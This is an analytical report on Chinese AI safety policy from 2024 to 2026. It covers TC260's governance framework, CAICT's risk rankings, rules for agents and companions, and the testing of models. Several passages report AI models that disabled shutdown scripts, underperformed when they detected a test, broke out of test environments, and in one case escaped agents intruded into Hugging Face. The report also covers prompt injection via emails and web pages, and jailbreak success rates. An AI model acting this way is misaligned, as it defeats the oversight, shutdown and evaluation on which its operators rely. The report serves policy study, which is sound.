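People generally treat what appears in *Qiushi* as a political guideline for the Party, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). Matt Sheehan called the *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, as jacquesthibs reports. But others could read it as the journal's own view, since it is a signed article rather than a resolution or a leader's speech. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so its inclusion was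 not an editorial oversight.

The warning takes up one sentence of the essay, at the end of a passage on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The author asked for firm red lines and human control, but also for "reasonable" room for industry to experiment, and did not propose that anyone slow down. The author also sharply criticized foreign export controls. To build trust, the author suggested that countries start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which would leave the danger the author called most alarming until later.

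### Evidence of lower priority

The clearest official ranking of these risks is in a 24 November 2025 report by CAICT, MIIT's think tank. The report sorts risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. The table is based on Concordia AI's summary.

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High, and already present | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
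| Medium to low | Very high | Low in the near term | AI that becomes self-aware or escapes control |
| Low | Limited | Not specified | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage |

The researchers therefore ranked the risk of a chatbot leaking customers' data above that of an AI system escaping human control. They knew the international debate well. According to ChinAI, the four authors, who came from CAICT, its industry alliance, MIIT and the police ministry, cited foreign research throughout and listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks.

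CAICT's method underrates future risks. A technology that does not exist yet scores low on both likelihood and maturity, so the same fact lowers its risk score twice. For most products this does little harm, because regulators can act once the problem appears. Loss of control is different because the people who discover the problem may no longer be able to fix it. In CAICT's defence, nobody can write a good test for a system that does not exist, and its researchers did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

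CAICT's testing shows similar priorities. It found a serious present danger when it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, as non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Its general safety benchmark covered a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" in April 2024, but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. The November report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had stressed them before.

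Growth also comes first in the leaders' speeches. In the official summary of the April 2025 session, safety is in the fifth of six paragraphs on Xi's remarks, after chips, data, industry and talent. Xi's four points in Shanghai began with openness and innovation. According to *Premier says China's tech advancements an 'opportunity' for the world* (Chan, 2026), Li Qiang's main message in Dalian was that other countries should not see Chinese technology as a threat. In a newspaper article that Mint reprinted, people familiar with the government's thinking said the authorities did not want to regulate so much that China ended up in the second tier.

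In the July 2026 speech in Shanghai, safety came second of four subjects. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, wrote in DigiChina's 2026 forum that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks, or in a brief catch-all. Order is only a rough guide to priority, since Chinese speeches on technology nearly always open with development.

### Policy, diplomacy or both?

There is a good case that the language is mostly diplomacy. Ding, Li and Xi all spoke to foreign guests, and Xi in the same passage condemned "overstretching the national security concept", a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls. Lu argued that as Chinese models catch up and sell abroad, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign customers' concerns. *Qiushi* published its essay three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen.

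In September 2026, when American AI researchers and executives were calling for a slower pace, Chinese officials publicly accepted the risk of losing control of AI but rejected a slowdown. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as agreeing that countries must stop AI "getting out of control" and saying that the UN should play the main role. The state newspaper *Global Times* attacked the American company Anthropic's call to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic. Two days before Guo spoke, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had written instead about the danger of advanced American models to China's infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different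 from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear was of people using AI to tear society apart.

The case that these statements reflect policy rests on texts written for domestic readers, such as the plenum's study guide, the emergency plan and the January 2026 study session. Officials below the leadership also raised the subject first. TC260's Framework has described AI seizing resources and competing with humans for control since 2024. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish.

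Sheehan's explanation, in Thompson's article, accounts for more of the record than either of these. He argues that Americans interpret each new event as a step toward AGI, whereas China's political leaders look at the evidence without assuming that outcome. They see AI mainly as something that improves other industries. If so, their concern should grow with incidents, and there were several in 2026. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and in August a British government institute found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the limits of its test environment. But Xi raised the subject in January, so these incidents cannot explain why he did.

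Both motives are probably at work, and more speeches will not settle how much each counts. Other evidence could:

- *Cost to Chinese firms.* If regulators delayed a Chinese model because it might escape control, and not because of its political answers, that would be strong evidence of policy. Diplomacy requires no such sacrifice.
- *Chinese models as the example.* Chen warned about American systems. An official who was equally frank about Kimi K3 would gain little abroad by it.
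- *Tests.* Regulators could put self-replication and deception into the checks that companies must pass before launch.
- *Named duties.* Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in 2025 and 2026, and Qing Yuan repeated the list, but none of these texts gives the job to a particular agency.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou cited scientists' warnings about superintelligence as one reason. The proposal depends on a general AI law, and Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs one now.

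## 2024 to 2026: The AI Safety Governance Framework and rules for AI agents

In September 2024, about sixteen months before Xi began to speak of "loss of control", TC260 warned about AI that copies itself and tries to take control from people. The warning appeared in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework). TC260 has published a new version every September since, so the three texts show fairly well how official specialists' thinking has changed. Companies have no legal duty to follow any of them, so it matters how much of the Framework's content has ended up in binding documents.

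### Who writes the Framework

The CAC guides the drafting, and TC260 publishes each version during Cybersecurity Week, an annual public campaign. CNCERT, the emergency response team for computer networks, organised the drafting of version 2.0, according to the official notice that Geopolitechs translates. But TC260 gave the work on version 3.0 to the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website.

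| Version | Released | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Two classes of risk, matched with remedies |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | A third class of risk, five risk grades, a principle of preventing loss of control |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Separate treatment of agents and robots, an annex on managing agents |

According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, 26 research institutes, universities and companies worked on version 3.0 of the framework. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0. The official notices mention specialist bodies, research institutes and companies but no civil society groups, much like TC260's earlier work.

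Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the Framework with the voluntary AI risk guidance of the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. They conclude that TC260 wrote the Framework mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, although it publishes an official English translation of each version and presented the first as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 proposal for international rules. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic event a week before the UN General Assembly, where Chinese diplomats presented something else. The best evidence for a domestic audience is that four months after releasing version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to implement it, which foreign readers would have no use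 for.

### Three classes of risk and their remedies

The drafters of 3.0 sort risks by where they come from:

- *Inherent risks* are flaws in the technology itself, such as false answers, hidden bias, poisoned training data or faulty chips.
- *Application risks* come from the way people use AI, for example for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons, and from agents and robots that act in the world.
- *Derivative risks* are the wider consequences for society, from lost jobs and heavy energy use to AI that escapes human control.

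Version 1.0 had only the first two classes and put ethical questions under applications. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the derivative class as the main change to the list of risks.

In each version, TC260 matches the risks with technical measures and with "comprehensive governance measures", meaning laws, standards, training and cooperation. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) ends with a table of all the pairs. For poisoned training data, the technical measures are to use truthful data from legitimate sources, filter out errors, and keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training set. The governance measure is better regulation of data security.

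Other pairs don't work nearly as well. To stop people using AI for cyberattacks, the Framework proposes protecting models from interference and tampering, which does nothing about a user who asks an untampered model for malicious code. For failures of driverless cars and medical diagnosis, it lists tracing AI systems that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. That looks like a mistake in the table, because the measure just above it, limiting a system to its intended uses, would fit much better.

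Version 2.0 had a similar problem with open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks, including the danger that criminals will use them to train "malicious models". The only technical remedy it proposed was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others built on it, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) criticises both ways of releasing a model. Outsiders cannot easily check the safety rules inside a closed model, while users of an open one can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. This diagnosis is fair, and quite frank given that leading Chinese companies publish their models.

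The list also contains political complaints. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both count foreign export controls as an inherent risk of AI, and all three versions came out while the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips. Export controls belong on the list only if anquan is read in its security sense, as protection of the country's supplies, because they are not a flaw in the technology. The 2024 text also covers "ideological security" and "cognitive warfare".

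### Loss of control in the three versions

Version 1.0 of the framework covers AI escaping human control in one sentence at the end of its list of risks. The official English version describes a risk of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. The Straits Times translates the Chinese more cautiously, saying such a future "could not be ruled out".

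The table's remedy for this was that AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors should have efficient emergency controls. These would help if an AI system in a power station malfunctioned, but not much if a system had copied itself elsewhere or escaped from its developer's laboratory before any key sector had bought it.

Version 2.0 of the framework describes how humans might lose control of AI. An AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Chinese regulators usually watch a product, identify its problems and then write rules. They could not do this if a dangerous system appeared all at once.

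They also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to Sheehan and Singer, people were to keep the final decision at critical stages, and, for extreme situations, systems were to have "one-click control" and circuit breakers that would halt them when they crossed a limit. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. Another commentary on the CAC's website linked the new principle to threats to human survival.

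A switch only works if the AI system lets people use it. In a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" in 3.0, TC260 listed three things that models had done, citing industry reports but naming no model:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
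- Some broke out of their test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real outside systems.

The last of these closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, two months before 3.0 came out. Version 1.0 listed AI acquiring resources without permission as a distant ethical risk. Version 3.0 lists it as an inherent risk of present models, a few lines below false answers, but still classes AI escaping human control altogether as a derivative risk.

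The preface to version 3.0 also says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise and improve themselves. It urges people to stay alert to whether its speed and direction might go beyond what humans can foresee and control. The framework's principles add risks to human survival to those that call for timely action. On shared rules for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI, they call only for "study" (研究), in a sentence that still makes innovation the "first priority".

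Models that hide their abilities are a particular problem for the Chinese system because it relies heavily on testing. TC260 acknowledged that such behaviour challenges the "effectiveness of safety evaluation". In state broadcaster 央广网's report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the planned remedy, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. This would catch a company that cheats but would do less against a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, since every layer consists of tests or depends on them.

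Regulators could get better evidence by looking at how a model behaves inside the company during training and everyday work. Anthropic has advocated independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

### Grading a system

Version 1.0 only mentioned that officials should grade AI systems. TC260 introduced five grades of risk in version 2.0: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Assessors grade a system by what people use it for, how intelligent it is, and how many people use it.

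Suppose a bank builds an agent that answers customers' questions and can move money between their accounts.

| Criterion | Trial with 200 employees | Launch to 50 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Finance, with small sums | Finance, with people's savings |
| Level of intelligence | High, because it plans and makes transfers itself | The same |
| Scale | Small | Very large, so one flaw could affect millions of accounts at once |
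| Plausible grade | Moderate | Major |

The last row is an estimate, because Sheehan and Singer describe the system as fairly high-level and TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. A bank regulator might reasonably put the trial one grade higher. But the example shows that the system is good at distinguishing between uses of the same software. The grade rises from one column to the other because an error would do more harm.

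The grading scheme is less suited to frontier AI. A laboratory's most capable unreleased model has no customers and perhaps no defined use, so it would look harmless on two of the three criteria. Yet the models that broke into outside systems did so during testing. A regulator could sensibly let a very high level of intelligence determine the grade by itself, and version 3.0 leaves room for other criteria. However, the national standard meant to put the grades into practice deals with grading AI *applications*. TC260 asked for volunteers to help draft the standard ten days after version 2.0 came out, and in April 2026 it was still on the committee's list of work for the year.

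The practical advice in version 2.0 was also more detailed. TC260 organised it by stages in a system's life instead of separately for developers, providers and users. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures, such as being able to restore an earlier version of a model during development, checking outside tools for flaws before launch, and keeping logs during operation.

### Agents

An AI agent can answer questions like a chatbot, but it can also send emails, pay bills or delete files. The May 2026 policy on agents defines them, in Sinocism's translation, as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on their own. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that this ability to act led TC260 to revise its text. He explained that until recently people mostly copied things from the physical world into computers,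 but agents carry what happens in computers out into the physical world (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

OpenClaw, an agent that anyone can install, made agent security urgent for Chinese officials in early 2026. AI Safety in China describes the official response. On 5 February MIIT's database of software flaws reported fairly high risks in some versions. In mid-March CNCERT described how hidden instructions in a web page could make OpenClaw leak its user's data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's lobster mascot, and the phrase got over a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, configuring and removing the program safely.

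In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 divided the security risks of agents into four types. The examples in the table come from *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a law firm's advice to companies, published on Mondaq.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The agent has too much access, or someone takes over its credentials | An ordinary user gets an administrator's agent to create an account with login details it has stored |
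| Planning | The agent misunderstands its task, or an attacker changes the task | Hidden text in an email makes an agent send customer data to a stranger |
| Tools | Someone tampers with a tool or with the data it returns | A fake email tool secretly copies messages to an attacker |
| Memory | The agent relies on false or stolen records | Someone repeatedly gives a travel agent false ticket prices, and it approves orders at those prices |

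OhmyNews compares the annex on agents to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the access it needs. A person must approve high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and shuts down any processes still running. China had already published a guidance standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026.

These controls are sensible, and most do not depend on the agent behaving well, because other software enforces them. They protect a company against mistakes and against outsiders who hijack its agents. They are weaker against an agent that can find a flaw in the software restraining it, which is how models have escaped test environments.

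The government's own policy on agents came four months before 3.0. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued it on 8 May 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The policy lists "operational loss of control" among the risks and calls on developers to get better at noticing, interrupting, blocking and undoing improper behaviour by agents. It also says users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say.

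"Operational loss of control" is much narrower than TC260's scenario of an AI that seeks power. It would include an agent that deletes the wrong database. The narrower meaning is probably more useful to a regulator, because such failures happen and an inspector can check whether a company can stop and undo them. It could also help with the larger problem, since a company that cannot interrupt an agent making a mistake could not stop one that was trying to evade control.

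Mondaq classes the text as a policy document, although The Standard describes it as rules that impose requirements on developers. The document directs officials and signals to companies what to expect, but it creates no new legal duties. Mondaq's lawyers warn that a company whose agent leaks data or makes wrong payments may already be liable under laws on cybersecurity, personal data, contracts and consumer protection.

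The planned national standard on agent safety would change companies' legal obligations, because compliance would be mandatory. The Standard reports that Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. The contents of the agent safety standard will show whether regulators have operational failures or more serious dangers in mind. One hint is that on 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

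Beijing's interest in agents extends beyond security. The May policy has "innovative development" in its title, and *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that just over two weeks earlier, a government office blocked a foreign company from buying Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of general-purpose agents.

### AI companions

The rule on AI companions went further than the documents on agents by binding companies directly. In December 2025 the CAC published a draft for chatbots that imitate people and form emotional bonds with users. Companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours and hand the conversation to a person if a user threatened suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use such a service for emotional companionship. Officials later tightened the requirement for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI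 partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

The new requirements have already led some major platforms to suspend their role-play characters pending a review, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*, a privacy professionals' newsletter. So Chinese regulators are willing to make firms withdraw popular AI products for reasons other than politics. The harms at issue are emotional dependence and damage to children, which worry parents and are easy to explain. As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet withdrawn a Chinese model because it might escape control.

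### TC260's new working group

In March 2026, TC260 created a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen. Until then, a group for new technologies had dealt with AI alongside subjects such as quantum computing. At the new group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. According to AI Safety in China, the new group may speed up the writing of standards.

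The work plan that TC260 published four days later is much closer to the needs of ordinary companies. Its six priorities were grading applications, rating the maturity of companies' safety work, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails and data protection. None is about weapons or models that deceive their testers, though the work on agents and guardrails could touch on both. The group also has to update the 2025 list of planned standards, which still followed version 1.0 of the Framework that spring.

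CAICT's Wei Kai is a vice-chair of the group, and CAICT has gone further in its own testing. In February 2026 it added a section on frontier risks to its safety benchmark, covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. This reversed a trend from 2025, when its published results had narrowed. But the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories, so it was unclear when it would publish results on deception.

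### The Cybersecurity Law and a general AI law

In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, one of China's main laws on networks and data. The article, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It gives regulators a firm legal basis for later rules, but it adds no duties for companies, and the 2017 plan already covered most of its subjects.

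Chinese legal scholars have argued for years about whether to have a separate AI law. Supporters quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law Recent Developments* point out that the existing laws on data and personal information each cover one ingredient of AI, and that local regulations rank too low to govern a technology used nationwide. Zhang Linghan, lead author of one of the scholars' drafts, defended the government when it seemed to drop the idea in 2025. According to AI Safety in China's summary of two newspaper essays, Zhang thought AI needed changes throughout the legal system, including to the road traffic law.

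Officials have since become more eager to legislate. The State Council's work plan for 2026 called for faster legislation on the healthy development of AI. In August a senior foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation, and in November the NDRC promised faster legislation. None of these statements commits the government to a single AI law, and Zhang's approach of amending many laws would also satisfy them.

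If China passes a general AI law, it will probably address extreme risks in some form, since the scholars most involved now write about them. In the spring of 2026, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined a fourth version of its model law. It would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess risks, and to take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, who wrote a competing draft, made a similar argument, and some scholars now contribute to both projects. A third group, at Nanjing University, published a short draft of general principles in April. No legislator has adopted any of these texts, and the scholars may be further ahead of the government on extreme risks than they seem.

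### Is the Framework only a list?

The Framework lists dozens of risks but does not say at what point a company must act or what happens if it fails to. As a technical committee, TC260 has no power to impose penalties, but it could have proposed thresholds, so their absence is the more serious weakness.

Framework 1.0 called for officials to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but gave no number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and requires the developer to assess that risk and report serious incidents. This measure is crude, because efficient methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing, but companies can tell whether it applies to them. Chinese regulators have also used numerical thresholds. The draft rule on AI companions required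 a safety assessment at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, but no Chinese rule sets a numerical threshold for what a model can do.

Wen Yuheng replies that regulators can use the Framework to judge companies even though it is not law, and that companies that follow it earn customers' trust. There is a good precedent, since firms largely followed TC260's non-binding 2024 document when they assessed their own chatbots for the CAC. Issuing guidance rather than law also lets TC260 react quickly. It wrote about models breaking out of tests within months of the incidents, faster than any legislature is likely to act.

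The reply is most convincing for the parts of the Framework that are specific enough for an official and a company to agree on whether the company has complied.

| Proposal | Version | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | 1.0 | Binding since 2025 |
| Registration of systems above a capability threshold | 1.0 | No threshold announced |
| Emergency response to AI incidents | 1.0 | A guide from TC260, not binding |
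| Grading of applications | 2.0 | Standard in preparation |
| Safety of agents | 3.0 | Mandatory standard in preparation |
| Shared rules on catastrophic risk | 3.0 | A call for study |

Labels are the defenders' best example, and Sheehan and Singer cite them, but the CAC had already required labels for synthetic media before the Framework existed, so a labelling standard would probably have come anyway. The agent standard is a better test because it began with incidents and official warnings that had little to do with political content. The main evidence against the defenders is the generative AI standard, which TC260 finished after publishing version 1.0 of the Framework and which still left out self-replication and deception.

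A CAC official has admitted that the checks are incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, of the data and technology centre that helped draft 3.0, told state television that regular professional testing was urgently needed for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Engineers already know how to look for these problems, but tests for a model that hides its abilities are much harder to design.

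## 2023 to 2026: What Chinese AI developers promise, publish and do

Chinese rules leave much of the work on frontier risks to developers. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan has explained that the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to the summary of an interview with Zhang in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the rules rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt company reports to the government. Companies have made their own promises since 2024, and there are now enough outside tests to compare some of those promises with what the companies did.

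### Seoul and the industry alliance

In May 2024 AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them, and to publish its plan for doing this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

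The Chinese companies missed the deadline. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written in the second half of 2025, found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. Chinese companies that wanted to write a framework had plenty of examples to follow. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had one, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

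In December 2024 the CAICT-led industry alliance (AIIA), which had drafted a vaguer pledge in 2019, published its own safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Their promises closely resemble the Seoul ones in subject:

- to set up safety teams and manage risks throughout a model's life;
- to red-team models before release;
- to protect training data and infrastructure;
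- to tell the public more about what models can do and where they fail;
- to support research on the safety of frontier systems.

These commitments are harder to check than the Seoul deadline, because a company can call almost any compliance office a safety team. Nobody is known to have audited the signatories. The commitments have still earned the 17 companies credit abroad, and China Daily pointed out that the International AI Safety Report 2026 mentions the companies.

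The alliance's commitments came out again in July 2025 under CnAISDA, with slightly more on international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek was missing from this round and has given no public reason. Its absence is hard to interpret because two months later it published more about the safety of one of its models than Chinese companies usually do.

### DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*

In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, the reasoning model that had made the company famous that January. The paper's supplement includes a safety evaluation. DeepSeek's researchers ran public benchmarks and their own tests, in several languages, and tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They judged the model itself moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found it much safer with DeepSeek's risk control system around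 it. They also admitted that R1's better reasoning could make dangerous instructions more workable if someone jailbroke it.

The better result does not apply to anyone who downloads the weights and runs R1 without the risk control system. The evaluation also came out eight months after the weights did, too late to inform the decision to release them. DeepSeek did not regularly publish such evaluations, either. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, compares DeepSeek and Alibaba with OpenAI, which delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra testing. OpenAI trained a copy to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

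### Shanghai AI Lab's red and yellow lines

The most detailed Chinese framework for frontier risks comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, rather than from a company. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Its guiding idea is the lab's "AI-45° Law", under which safety should improve as fast as capability, forming a 45-degree line when one is plotted against the other.

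The lab places a model roughly as follows:

1. Testers take one of seven risk areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.
2. They describe how the harm could happen, including where the model runs, who or what would cause the harm, and which abilities that would take.
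3. They test the model for those abilities.
4. They compare the results with two limits. A *yellow line* is an early warning, and a *red line* marks a risk that nobody should accept.
5. Below the yellow line the model is in the green zone, and the developer can deploy it normally and keep watching it. Between the lines it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Above the red line the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

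For self-replication, for example, the testers might imagine an agent with access to a company's cloud account. The danger would come from the model itself, which would need to copy its weights to another machine and run them there. A model that can do this in an undefended test but fails against ordinary security would plausibly fall between the two lines.

No model crossed a red line in the 2025 tests. Most stayed in the green zone for deception and self-replication, though some reasoning models reached the yellow zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. On biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models and said firmer conclusions would take more detailed study.

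Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the lab converging with American and British work in both the risks it studies and the methods it uses. The lab used the British government's testing software. Clark also concluded that China cares about the same AI safety risks as the West. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* objected that the Party's definitions of "safety" make up a substantial part of the CAC's tests. Clark's conclusion is fair for the lab but too broad for China as a whole. The framework resembles what the Seoul signatories promised to write, but no company has to adopt it, and the lab can suspend only its own models.

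### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI later turned this kind of testing into a regular series. In late 2025 it launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which follows models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In each of four risk areas, Concordia runs benchmarks that test a model's capabilities and benchmarks that test its safeguards. Greater capabilities raise the model's risk index, and better safeguards lower it. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covers changes over a year.

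| Risk area | Rise in the highest risk index | Some results behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% | The top score for exploiting software flaws went from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Biology | 38% | Four models beat human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols; only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions in one test |
| Chemistry | 17% | 25% of models refused fewer than 40% of harmful questions |
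| Loss of control | 50% | 30% of models scored below 50 on an honesty test |

Concordia AI's results varied among both American and Chinese developers. It found that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had stayed at low risk in every area, while Grok, from the American company xAI, had the steepest rise in loss-of-control risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk, which then fell. Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biological risk, though Tencent had already discussed value alignment in a January 2024 report on large models.

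Only Claude and GPT scored above 80 in every test against 31 jailbreak methods. Models that reason step by step were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, which raised their risk.

Two features of the method limit what the scores can show:

- The loss-of-control score leans on honesty. A model that misrepresents itself is a reasonable warning sign, but an honest model could still be hard to stop.
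- A safety score describes a model as its developer released it. Concordia found open-weight models about as safe as closed ones except in biology, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals that earned the score.

Later editions were less reassuring. According to the headline of the May 2026 report, listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse had improved while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. In August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so some of the increase could come from the new version rather than the models.

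### CAICT's tests of company models

CAICT benefits from companies' cooperation through the industry alliance. Its tests of 15 coding models in July 2025 covered nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. Amateurs could often get working attack code from the models, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time. They rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks, according to Concordia AI.

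CAICT did not name the models in most of its published results. A bank choosing a coding model can learn that two of the 15 tested were high-risk, but not which two, and their developers face little public pressure to fix them. Where CAICT did name a model, the problem was often political content. With Ant Group, a financial technology company, it tested the largest version of DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which it called a "new type of content security risk". It also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when someone tried to induce it.

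A Peking University group found another flaw in R1. A harmless phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree, a standard idea in computer science, could make the model reason without stopping, and so could random characters. This is a safety problem in the engineering sense, because an attacker could use it to waste a company's computing power.

For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The tests covered coding models, agents, AI smartphones and the platforms companies use to build models. Participation is voluntary, so companies with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to stay away. According to CAICT, foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

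### American and British tests

Foreign governments have been readier to name the models they test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. It found that:

- With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
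- Agents built on that model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had slipped into their task. In simulations they sent phishing emails and stole login details.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives.

The politics around this test are a reason to treat its results with some caution. The Trump administration's AI plan had ordered it, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". American models were also bound to do better in a comparison of how often models repeat Party narratives. The jailbreaking result is more believable, because CAICT and Concordia, which have no reason to embarrass Chinese companies, also found weak safeguards. Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and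 rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models.

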